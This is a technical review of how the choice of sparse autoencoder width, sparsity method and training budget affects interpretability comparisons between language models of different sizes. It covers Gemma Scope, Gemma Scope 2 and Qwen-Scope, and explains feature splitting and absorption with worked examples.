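# Choosing sparse autoencoder width and sparsity for comparisons across model sizes

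## What width and sparsity are, and why they complicate comparisons between models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a language model, called the subject model, into parts a person can inspect. The SAE learns a long list of candidate parts and uses a few of them to rebuild the subject model's internal state at each word the subject model reads. The SAE's width is the length of the list, and its sparsity is how few parts it uses at once. Both depend on settings that the experimenter chooses. An experimenter who compares a small subject model with a large one has to choose these settings for each model, and the choices can change the result of the comparison.

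Researchers compare models of different sizes because much research on the insides of neural networks uses small models, while the models they most want to understand are large. Anthropic's early SAE work used a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) cites that limitation as a reason for trying the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model.

Whether findings from small models hold in larger ones is an open question. *Position* (2025), which calls for frontier laboratories to release small versions of their models, argues that what holds in a small model should hold in its larger version, because internal representations grow more alike as models scale and capabilities improve smoothly. But experiments on small models cannot establish this alone, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, so the experiments also have to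 be run at the larger scale.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared one kind of attention head (a component that moves information between words) across the Pythia models, an open family of many sizes. The heads developed similarly in models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, though earlier and to higher peaks in the larger ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a starker difference. When researchers switched off one neuron that responds to French text, loss (the model's prediction error) rose by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

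That test needed no SAE, because neurons come with the model. Many properties have no neuron of their own.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The length of that vector is the hidden size, $d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two models, Pythia-70M, which has a hidden size of 512, and Pythia-410M, which has a hidden size of 1,024.

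A feature is a property that the subject model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more features than this by using directions that overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up traces of features whose directions overlap with it, but this interference stays small as long as few features are present at a time. A subject model may therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, and the actual number is unknown.

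### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the $M$ entries of $f(x)$ corresponds to one latent, whose direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The full set of directions is the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the subject model represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget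 that a latent may not correspond to any feature.

The width $M$ of a sparse autoencoder is its number of latents, and its expansion factor $M/d$ is the width divided by the model's hidden size $d$. Two models with different hidden sizes can match on width or on expansion factor, but not on both. At an expansion factor of 2, Pythia-70M gets 1,024 latents and Pythia-410M gets 2,048. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used the same width for two Qwen models. The 9-billion-parameter model has twice the hidden size of the 2-billion-parameter one, so its expansion factor was half as large.

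A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take $d = 4$ and $M = 8$, an expansion factor of 2, and let the activation be $x = (2.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.5)$. Three of the eight latents are active, with strengths 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the decoder offset is zero. Then

$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,(1, 0, 0, 0) + 1.0\,(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0.3,\ 0.4).$$

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in three of its four entries, so the squared error is 0.03. The first two directions overlap, as expected under superposition. Three latents are active on this token. L0, the standard measure of sparsity, is the number of active latents averaged over many tokens, so a sparse SAE has a low L0.

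### Three ways of imposing sparsity

The encoder computes a raw score for every latent before applying $\sigma$. Suppose the eight scores in the toy case are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.9. The three common designs differ in how they reduce these scores to a short list.

The oldest uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. By itself it would keep five latents here, two of them barely above zero. Training therefore adds an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths:

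$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty depends on the strength of the active latents as well as their number. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes how an encoder that lowers every score to silence weak latents also weakens the useful ones. In the toy case, lowering every score by 0.2 silences the two weak latents but reduces the three useful ones to 1.8, 0.8 and 0.3. This shrinkage raises the squared error from 0.03 to about 0.20. The user also can't set L0 directly. They choose $\lambda$, train, count the active latents and try another $\lambda$ if the count is wrong.

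TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and zeroes the others, so $k = 3$ gives 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 at their full values. The user sets L0 directly, because L0 is $k$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists simpler comparison between models among TopK's advantages. To compare TopK with other designs at an equal L0, the paper had to interpolate the others' results, because those designs could not be set to an exact L0. A drawback is that a token that carries a lot of information gets the same number of latents as one that carries little. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average number of latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens.

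JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A score below the threshold becomes zero and a score above it passes through unchanged. With thresholds of 0.3 the toy case again keeps 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, but a token with four scores above 0.3 would keep four. In the basic version the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, so the user is back to tuning $\lambda$ and counting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also give a version that charges for distance from a chosen target:

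$$\lambda \left( \frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents on the token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use a similar quadratic penalty. It steers L0 towards the target during training without guaranteeing it, so a JumpReLU comparison should rest on the L0 that someone measured afterwards.

### Measuring what the SAE leaves out

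An SAE never rebuilds the activation perfectly, and there are two usual ways of saying how far off it is. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the average squared error by the error of a lazy alternative, which is to predict the mean activation every time:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than guessing the mean activation. If the mean activation in the toy case were zero, guessing it would give a squared error of 7.40 on that token, compared with 0.03 for the SAE, a ratio of 0.4%. A real FVU divides the SAE's average error over many tokens by the average error from guessing the mean.

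FVU counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the subject model's predictions. Delta loss measures how much the subject model's prediction loss rises when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in its computation. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly similar at all the places in the network where they trained SAEs, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes information to all later ones. They conjecture that a small error there raises the loss more because all later computation depends on the residual stream.

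Delta loss also has to be interpreted against a reference scale, and the choice of scale can change how good an SAE looks. When Gao and colleagues substituted an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the SAE scored a near-perfect 98.2% on a scale where zeroing the activation counts as 0%. But on the scale they prefer, the same SAE's loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

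Some latents rarely or never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues count it as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They also cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. With their countermeasures, 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent SAE were dead. Depending on the training recipe, the nominal width can therefore overstate the number of live latents by a factor of nearly three or by almost nothing, and readers can't see this if a comparison reports only $M$.

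### Why a count of latents is not a count of features

The experimenter chooses the number of latents before training, though it is easy to mistake that number for a finding about the subject model. Shi and colleagues warn that widths "specify fitted dictionaries, rather than feature counts", and Lieberum and colleagues say that many of the more than 30 million latents in their own release probably overlap. Good reconstruction does not show that a width is right either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible point, but it would reveal nothing.

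Suppose a small model has 20,000 features and a large one has 200,000, and a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on each. Suppose also, generously, that every latent captures exactly one feature and that training captures the most common features first. The researcher is looking for a rare type of feature, such as those for the names of chemical compounds. The small model has 400 of these, spread evenly between its 12,000th and 20,000th most common features. The large model has 10,000, spread evenly between its 30,000th and 200,000th.

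| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the model | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that 16,384 latents can cover | 82% | 8% |
| Chemical-name features in the model | 400 | 10,000 |
| Chemical-name latents at width 16,384 | 219 | 0 |
| Chemical-name latents at width 163,840 | 400 or more | 7,873 |

At the first width, the researcher would report that the small model represents chemistry in some detail and the large model does not represent it, even though the large model has 25 times as many chemistry features. Multiplying the autoencoder width by ten reverses this finding, although neither model has changed.

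Common features cause a different error. If each model has 100 punctuation features, all among its most common, both dictionaries contain 100 punctuation latents, which is 0.6% of each. But punctuation features make up 0.5% of all features in one model and 0.05% in the other.

The last row includes "or more" because 163,840 latents are far too many for a model with 20,000 features, and the extra latents can lead to feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a wide SAE replace one latent of a narrower SAE. For example, one chemical-name feature might turn up as three latents for three kinds of sentence. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. A latent for chemical names might not fire on "benzene" because "benzene" has its own latent. Splitting inflates counts, and absorption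 makes a general latent look narrower or less reliable than the feature it represents. A dictionary that is too narrow can merge features that tend to occur together into a single latent. All three effects break the example's assumption of one latent per feature.

The figures of 20,000 and 200,000 are invented, and the tenfold gap may be far off for any real pair of models. The direction of the gap is more plausible. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed $k$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. *Position* cites toy-model experiments in which a larger network gives each feature its own direction, which might suggest that the SAE's job gets easier. But those experiments give the same features more room, so they are weak evidence about a larger model that has also learned new features.

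This problem already arises in published comparisons. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares the percentage of latents that pass certain tests in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 32,768 latents for the first and 16,384 for the second. It lists the dictionaries among the likely causes of the gap it found. If 500 latents passed in each model, the rates would be 1.5% and 3.1%. Splitting would widen the gap further, because two latents that share a concept each get only part of the score a single latent would have had.

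Using the same SAE width for both models removes the difference in denominators but not the difference in coverage. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted latents that respond to one vocabulary item and found that their share fell from 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Both SAEs had 16,384 latents per layer, so their expansion factors were 7.1 for the 2B model (hidden size 2,304) and 4.6 for the 9B model (hidden size 3,584). The larger model may devote less of its capacity to single vocabulary items. Or it may have more features for the same number of latents to cover, so that the SAE left out some of those for single vocabulary items.

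## What published suites fixed at each model size

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers who compare models often use SAEs from a published suite. Its developers have already chosen the widths, the sparsity levels and the amount of training text for each model.

The table below covers four suites that span several sizes of one model family. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope in 2024 for Google's Gemma 2 models, and McDougall and colleagues built Gemma Scope 2 in 2025 for Gemma 3. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. He, Wang and colleagues describe a smaller suite for Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and promised to release the suite's weights in "the coming months".

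A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions. The expansion factors are for the residual stream. Developers abbreviate the widths differently, so 64K and 65K both mean 65,536, and 256K and 262K both mean 262,144. A dash means the developers gave no figure in their account of training.

| Suite | Subject model | Hidden size | Widths | Expansion factors | L0 settings | Training tokens | Version |
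|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16K, 65K | 7.1, 28 | vary | 4B, 8B | base |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16K, 131K | 4.6, 37 | vary | 4B, 8B | base, some instruct |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 131K | 28 | vary | 8B | base |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 16K, 65K, 262K, 1M | 26, 102, 410, 1,638 | 10, 50, 100, 150 | – | both |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | same | 14, 57, 228, 910 | same | – | both |
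| | Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | same | 6.4, 26, 102, 410 | same | – | both |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | same | 4.3, 17, 68, 273 | same | – | both |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | same | 3.0, 12, 49, 195 | same | – | both |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3.5 2B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50, 100 | – | base |
| | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B | 4,096 | 65K | 16 | 50, 100 | – | base |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | 5,120 | 82K | 16 | 50, 100 | – | instruct |
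| | Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K or 131K | 16 or 64 | 50 (32K), 100 (131K) | – | base |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 16K, 65K | 8, 32 | 80, 160 | 5B | instruct |
| | Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 16K | 6.4 | 80 | 7B | instruct |
| | Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 65K | 16 | 160 | 9B | instruct |

The Gemma Scope rows show the main widths. Lieberum and colleagues also trained autoencoders at seven widths, from 16K to 1M, at both layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model.

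### Equal width or equal expansion factor

Gemma Scope 2 has the same four widths at all five model sizes. The narrowest dictionary, with 16,384 latents, is about 26 times the hidden size of the 270M model and about 3 times that of the 27B model. An SAE with $M$ latents and input dimension $d$ has roughly $2Md$ weights, because the encoder and the decoder each have one weight per latent per dimension. The widest dictionary is 1,638 times the hidden size of the 270M model, so an SAE of that width has about 1.3 billion weights there, around five times as many as the model itself.

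*Qwen-Scope* keeps the expansion factor at 16 for its dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Width therefore rises with hidden size, from 32,768 latents for the smallest models to 81,920 for the 27B model. In Gemma 3, this equal-expansion policy would give the 270M model 10,240 latents and the 27B model 86,016, or 8.4 times as many.

An expansion factor sets autoencoder width as a multiple of hidden size, which can be a poor guide to how large a model is. The 30B-A3B model in the table is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks and so uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Its hidden size is 2,048, the same as the dense 1.7B model's, so at an expansion factor of 16 the autoencoders for both models have 32,768 latents.

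The Qwen Team also trained 131,072-latent dictionaries for the mixture-of-experts models. But these have a $k$ of 100, while the 32,768-latent dictionaries for the same models have a $k$ of 50. A researcher who finds different features in the two can't tell whether the extra width or active latents caused the difference.

The narrower dictionary is more useful for a comparison across sizes. At $k = 50$, the SAEs for the 1.7B model and the 30B-A3B model have the same hidden size, width, expansion factor and L0, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between equal width and equal expansion. The 32,768 latents may still cover much less of what the larger model represents, and the two models differ in architecture as well as size.

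Gemma Scope gives the 2B and 9B models the same narrow width, but its wider option is 65K for the 2B model and 131K for the 9B model. The 9B model therefore has a smaller expansion factor than the 2B model at the narrow width and a larger one at the wider option, so Gemma Scope follows neither policy throughout.

It does, however, allow a comparison under both policies. A researcher can compare the 131K dictionary at layer 22 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B with two dictionaries at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, which is at about the same relative depth. One has 65K latents and the same expansion factor, 28.4, because the hidden size of the 27B model is exactly twice that of the 2B model. The other has the same width, 131K. All three were trained on 8 billion tokens. If the difference between the models changes sign from one comparison to the other, it depends on the choice of width.

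Gemma Scope 2 also allows expansion factors to be matched between some model sizes, because its widths are a factor of four apart. The hidden size of the 4B model is four times that of the 270M model, so a 16K dictionary on the 270M model has the same expansion factor as a 65K dictionary on the 4B model. The larger widths pair up in the same way. The 270M and 27B models have no exact match, and their closest available expansion factors differ by a factor of about two.

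McDougall and colleagues also trained the full set of widths at the same relative depths in each model, at layers 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. The halfway layer is layer 9 in the 270M model and layer 31 in the 27B model. All other layers have only the 16K and 262K widths. The 1M width exists only for the residual stream.

The suite that He and colleagues describe has no setting common to its three models. The 1.7B model shares a width of 16K and an L0 of 80 with the 4B model, and a width of 65K and an L0 of 160 with the 8B model. The 4B and 8B models share no setting. Plotting a trend across the three sizes would therefore require changing both width and L0 partway. The 8B dictionaries also stop at layer 8 of 36, so they allow no comparison in the middle or late layers.

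Llama Scope (He et al., 2024) covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with SAE widths of 32K and 128K, which are 8 and 32 times the model's hidden size of 4,096. Because it covers one model size, its developers didn't have to choose between using the same width and the same expansion factor across sizes. Using Llama Scope in a comparison across sizes requires adding another model family, which has a different architecture, different training data and usually a different SAE recipe.

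In their overview of the suites, He and colleagues omit the 1M-width dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 and the 128K-width ones in *Qwen-Scope*, so researchers choosing dictionaries should check each suite's own documentation.

### How the suites set sparsity

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs at each site with different penalty coefficients $\lambda$ and labelled each SAE with the L0 it reached. They first rescaled the activations to a common average size so a given $\lambda$ would behave more similarly across layers and sites.

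Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository contains SAEs for the 2B model's residual stream. At layer 2 and a width of 16K, it lists SAEs with average L0s of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. A researcher who wants to compare 2B and 9B SAEs at equal L0 has to find the closest pair, or measure the quantity of interest at several L0s and interpolate.

McDougall and colleagues switched to target sparsity values in Gemma Scope 2. Their paper lists 10 and 100 at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 at the four selected depths. Google's documentation page for the 4B instruct dictionaries, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, labels targets of 10 to 20 "small", 30 to 60 "medium" and 60 to 150 "large".

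The two descriptions are compatible, since 10 falls in the small range, 50 in the medium range, and 100 and 150 in the large range. But a label doesn't give the exact target. According to the paper, "large" means 100 in the set that covers every layer and 150 in the set for the four depths. The ranges also suggest that some dictionaries have targets between the listed values, and neither document explains what determines those targets. Two dictionaries labeled "large" could have targets that differ by a factor of 2.5. The exact value is in the configuration file that comes with each SAE.

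Google recommends medium sparsity and a width of 64K or 256K for most purposes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), which used the suite at all five model sizes, notes that medium dictionaries exist only at some layers. Comparing models layer by layer therefore requires the small or large setting, at 16K or 262K latents.

*Qwen-Scope* uses TopK with a $k$ of 50 or 100. Like Gemma Scope 2, it does not raise L0 for larger models, so in both suites the number of dimensions per active latent grows with model size. An L0 of 50 gives one active latent for every 13 dimensions in Gemma 3 270M and one for every 108 in Gemma 3 27B.

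When the number of active latents per token is fixed, the share of the dictionary that is active changes with model size only if the width does. In Gemma Scope 2, an L0 of 50 at a width of 16K makes 0.31% of latents active on an average token, whatever the model size. In *Qwen-Scope*, a $k$ of 50 is 0.15% of the dictionary for the 2B model but 0.06% for the 27B model, because the larger model has a wider dictionary with the same $k$. This difference alone makes a typical latent fire 2.5 times less often in the 27B model.

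Descriptions of Llama Scope seem to conflict. He et al. list it as TopK, while Bolik et al. list its dictionaries as JumpReLU but also call the suite "TopK-style". Both descriptions would be right if the developers trained the SAEs with TopK and converted them afterwards. McDougall et al. describe such a conversion for BatchTopK. After training, the developer gives each latent a threshold based on how strongly it activated during training, chosen so that roughly the same latents stay active. A user of a converted SAE has to measure L0 rather than assume it equals $k$.

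### Training text, token budgets and model versions

Training-token budgets in Gemma Scope depend on SAE width, not model size. SAEs with 16K latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 1M latents on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion. Comparing the 2B and 9B models at equal width therefore also keeps the number of training tokens equal.

Widths are harder to compare because the training budget rises from about 4 billion tokens for the 16K SAEs to 8 billion for the 131K SAEs and 16 billion for the 1M SAEs. Training tokens per latent fall from about 244,000 to 61,000 and then 15,000. A feature that fires on one token in a million would occur about 4,000 times in the training text of a 16K SAE and 16,000 times in that of a 1M SAE. The 1M SAE was therefore trained on more examples of each feature, but it also had 64 times as many latents to train. Comparisons between 32K and 524K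 latents are the easiest to interpret because the budget stays at 8 billion tokens across that range.

McDougall and colleagues don't state token counts for Gemma Scope 2. They say they largely kept the first suite's methods and describe only the details that differ. This implies the same budgets of 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens, but they don't confirm it.

The Gemma 3 suite changes the training objective in two ways. It adds a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, at several nested widths. Bolik and colleagues note that this is known to reduce feature absorption. It also adds a penalty on latents that fire very often, which McDougall and colleagues found could entirely eliminate latents active more than 10% of the time. Both changes apply at every Gemma 3 size, so they matter less for comparisons within Gemma 3 than for comparisons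 between a Gemma 2 model from the first suite and a Gemma 3 model from the second, where the SAE training method changes along with the subject model.

The suites also differ in which version of each model they cover. McDougall and colleagues provide base and instruct dictionaries at every size. They trained the base dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's own training text, drawn from the same distribution for all five models. They then trained these dictionaries further on conversations to make the instruct versions. The user prompts came from public datasets, and each Gemma model wrote its own replies, so the 270M and 27B instruct dictionaries were trained on different text. If the larger model writes more varied replies, its dictionary might contain a wider range of latents partly for that reason. The base dictionaries avoid this problem, so they are a better starting point for a comparison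 across sizes.

*Qwen-Scope* uses base models for the 2B and 9B sizes of Qwen3.5 but an instruct model for 27B, and its section on training doesn't explain why. A trend across the three sizes would therefore mix the effect of scale with the effect of instruction training. The second effect may be modest, since McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results in which SAEs trained on a base model needed few new latents to work on its instruct version. But those results come from other models, so within Qwen3.5 it is safer to compare only 2B and 9B.

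He and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on instruct models, using a public collection of educational web pages. The training sets grew with model size, from 5 billion tokens for the 1.7B model to 7 billion for the 4B and 9 billion for the 8B. At a width of 65K, the 8B dictionary had 1.8 times as much training data as the 1.7B one. The extra data could make the larger model's dictionary look better for reasons unrelated to the model, but it could also offset the difficulty of fitting a larger activation vector.

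Two SAEs trained on the same model with identical settings will differ because they start from different random weights. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs with different random starts for one combination of width and L0 at the four selected depths. Researchers can use these runs to estimate how much two SAEs for one model differ before attributing a difference between models to scale.

### Why the developers chose these settings

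Compute and storage requirements explain a good deal about which dictionaries exist. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. Storage rises in proportion to hidden size, so the same number of tokens from the residual stream of the 27B model would need about 134 tebibytes.

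They accepted this drawback because they wanted SAEs at every layer, which they considered essential for circuit analysis, which traces how features in one part of a model affect features in another. They covered only three layers of the 27B model, probably because of cost, though they don't give a reason in their account of training. They also don't explain there why the wider option is 65K for the 2B model and 131K for the 9B.

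McDougall and colleagues give no reason for using equal widths in Gemma Scope 2. Equal widths do keep the SAEs for large models smaller. Going from Gemma 3 270M to 27B at a width of 16K raises the number of weights in the SAE by a factor of 8.4, from about 21 million to 176 million. Keeping the expansion factor at 25.6 would need about 138,000 latents on the 27B model and 1.5 billion weights, a factor of 71. But the suite includes dictionaries much wider than 138,000 latents for the 27B model, so limiting SAE size can't be the whole explanation, and equal widths may simply have been convenient.

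*Qwen-Scope* scales width with hidden size, but its section on training doesn't justify this choice. The Qwen Team says the wider mixture-of-experts dictionaries are meant to capture more fine-grained features. That reason could also apply to the dense models, which have no dictionaries wider than 16 times their hidden size. He et al. list the expense of training as a limitation and plan to add the remaining layers of the 8B model, but they don't explain their choice of widths or L0s.

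None of these explanations is about comparing models of different sizes. McDougall and colleagues list comparing features across layers, but not across models, among the problems their suite might help with.

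## Choosing the width: how the features found change with dictionary size

A dictionary that is more than wide enough for a small model may be too narrow for a large one. The effect on a comparison depends on how a dictionary changes as it widens. The cleanest way to study this is to train SAEs of several widths on one layer of one model. Some of the extra latents in a wider SAE represent features that the narrower one missed. Others are finer or combined versions of features the narrower one already had, so they add to the dictionary without covering anything new.

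### Why a wider SAE rearranges its features

Every common SAE design penalises or limits active latents, so training favours dictionaries that describe the same activation with fewer of them. Increasing the width makes more such dictionaries possible.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example with three features: pet, cat and dog. The feature directions are at right angles, and each feature has a strength of 1 when present. Every text is about a cat or a dog, so its activation is either pet + cat or pet + dog. The best dictionary depends on how many latents the SAE can use for these features.

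| Latents for the family | Directions learned | Active latents per text | Squared error per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 pet + 0.41 cat + 0.41 dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

With one latent, the SAE has a general pet latent that fires on every text. With two, it reconstructs every text exactly, but separate cat and dog latents replace the general one, which is called feature splitting. A third latent could be a general pet latent again, but using it would activate two latents per text instead of one without reducing the error, which is already zero. Under strong pressure towards sparsity, training therefore won't bring the general latent back.

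That conclusion depends on the fixed strengths. If some texts are strongly about pets and only slightly about cats, while others are the reverse, one pet + cat direction can't reproduce both proportions, so separate latents would reduce the error.

Feature absorption is a partial version of the same process, in which the general latent survives but has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, illustrate it with the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". Suppose that 25 of every 100 tokens start with S and that 5 of those 25 are "short". Let "starts with S" have the direction (1, 0) and "short" the direction (0, 1), each with a strength of 1. The activation is then (1, 1) on "short" and (1, 0) on the other 20 S-words. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of this perfectly:

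| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latents that fire on "short" | A and B | B only |
| Firings per 100 tokens | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sum of strengths per token | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| S-words on which A fires | 100% | 80% |

In the absorbing dictionary, latent B includes the "starts with S" direction along with its own, so latent A doesn't activate on "short". L0 falls by a sixth and the error doesn't change. The L1 penalty also falls, because one latent active at 1.41 adds less to it than two active at 1. But anyone who treats A as the model's "starts with S" feature will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

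Width matters because a narrow SAE has too few latents to give "short" its own. As the dictionary widens, more S-words get their own latents, and each of these can stop A from firing on its word. If every S-word had such a latent, A would no longer fire on any of them.

The firing rates in this example come from an experiment by Chanin and colleagues, who trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption for that pair, as in the table, but still learned the other two correctly. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

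A wider SAE can also combine unrelated features into single latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A wider SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the wider SAE would use 100 latents instead of 20, even though the network's features would be the same.

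The pressure to combine features has a limit, which Peng and colleagues illustrate with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" is efficient until the person has to describe a tree standing alone. They then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so the combined word no longer shortens the description. Combined latents should therefore be most common for features that rarely occur apart.

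### Splitting and absorption in language models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described feature splitting, in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Leask and colleagues recount one of its examples, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE this latent split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Latents for mathematical text in general likewise split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

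*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the later study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found both new coverage and feature splitting in larger SAEs. One larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all. Splitting appeared in the SAE with 34 million latents, which had neighbouring latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio where a smaller SAE had a broader San Francisco latent. These examples don't show how much of a wide dictionary each effect accounts for.

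Chanin and colleagues measured splitting and absorption on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K and 65K latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations, and found the latent that best matched it. They compared the two on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The probes scored higher than the latents in every dictionary, so the activations contained information that no single latent fully captured.

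The researchers traced one failure in detail. In a 16K dictionary at layer 3, the main "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The word latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. This effect vanished when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off, so the model had been using the absorbed part.

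To measure splitting, they trained probes on one latent, then two, then three, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, the letter L had separate latents for upper and lower case, while a second latent improved the probe for N only slightly. Splitting can therefore be uneven even among 26 very similar features, so a researcher can't correct for it by dividing every count by the same number.

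The absorption rate is the fraction of the words the probe classified correctly that show absorption. A word counts if all the main latents for its letter were inactive, and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Width may not explain all of the gap between the 16K and 65K dictionaries, because the 65K ones were also trained on twice as much text.

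Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The reported absorption rates are probably too low, because they exclude cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly.

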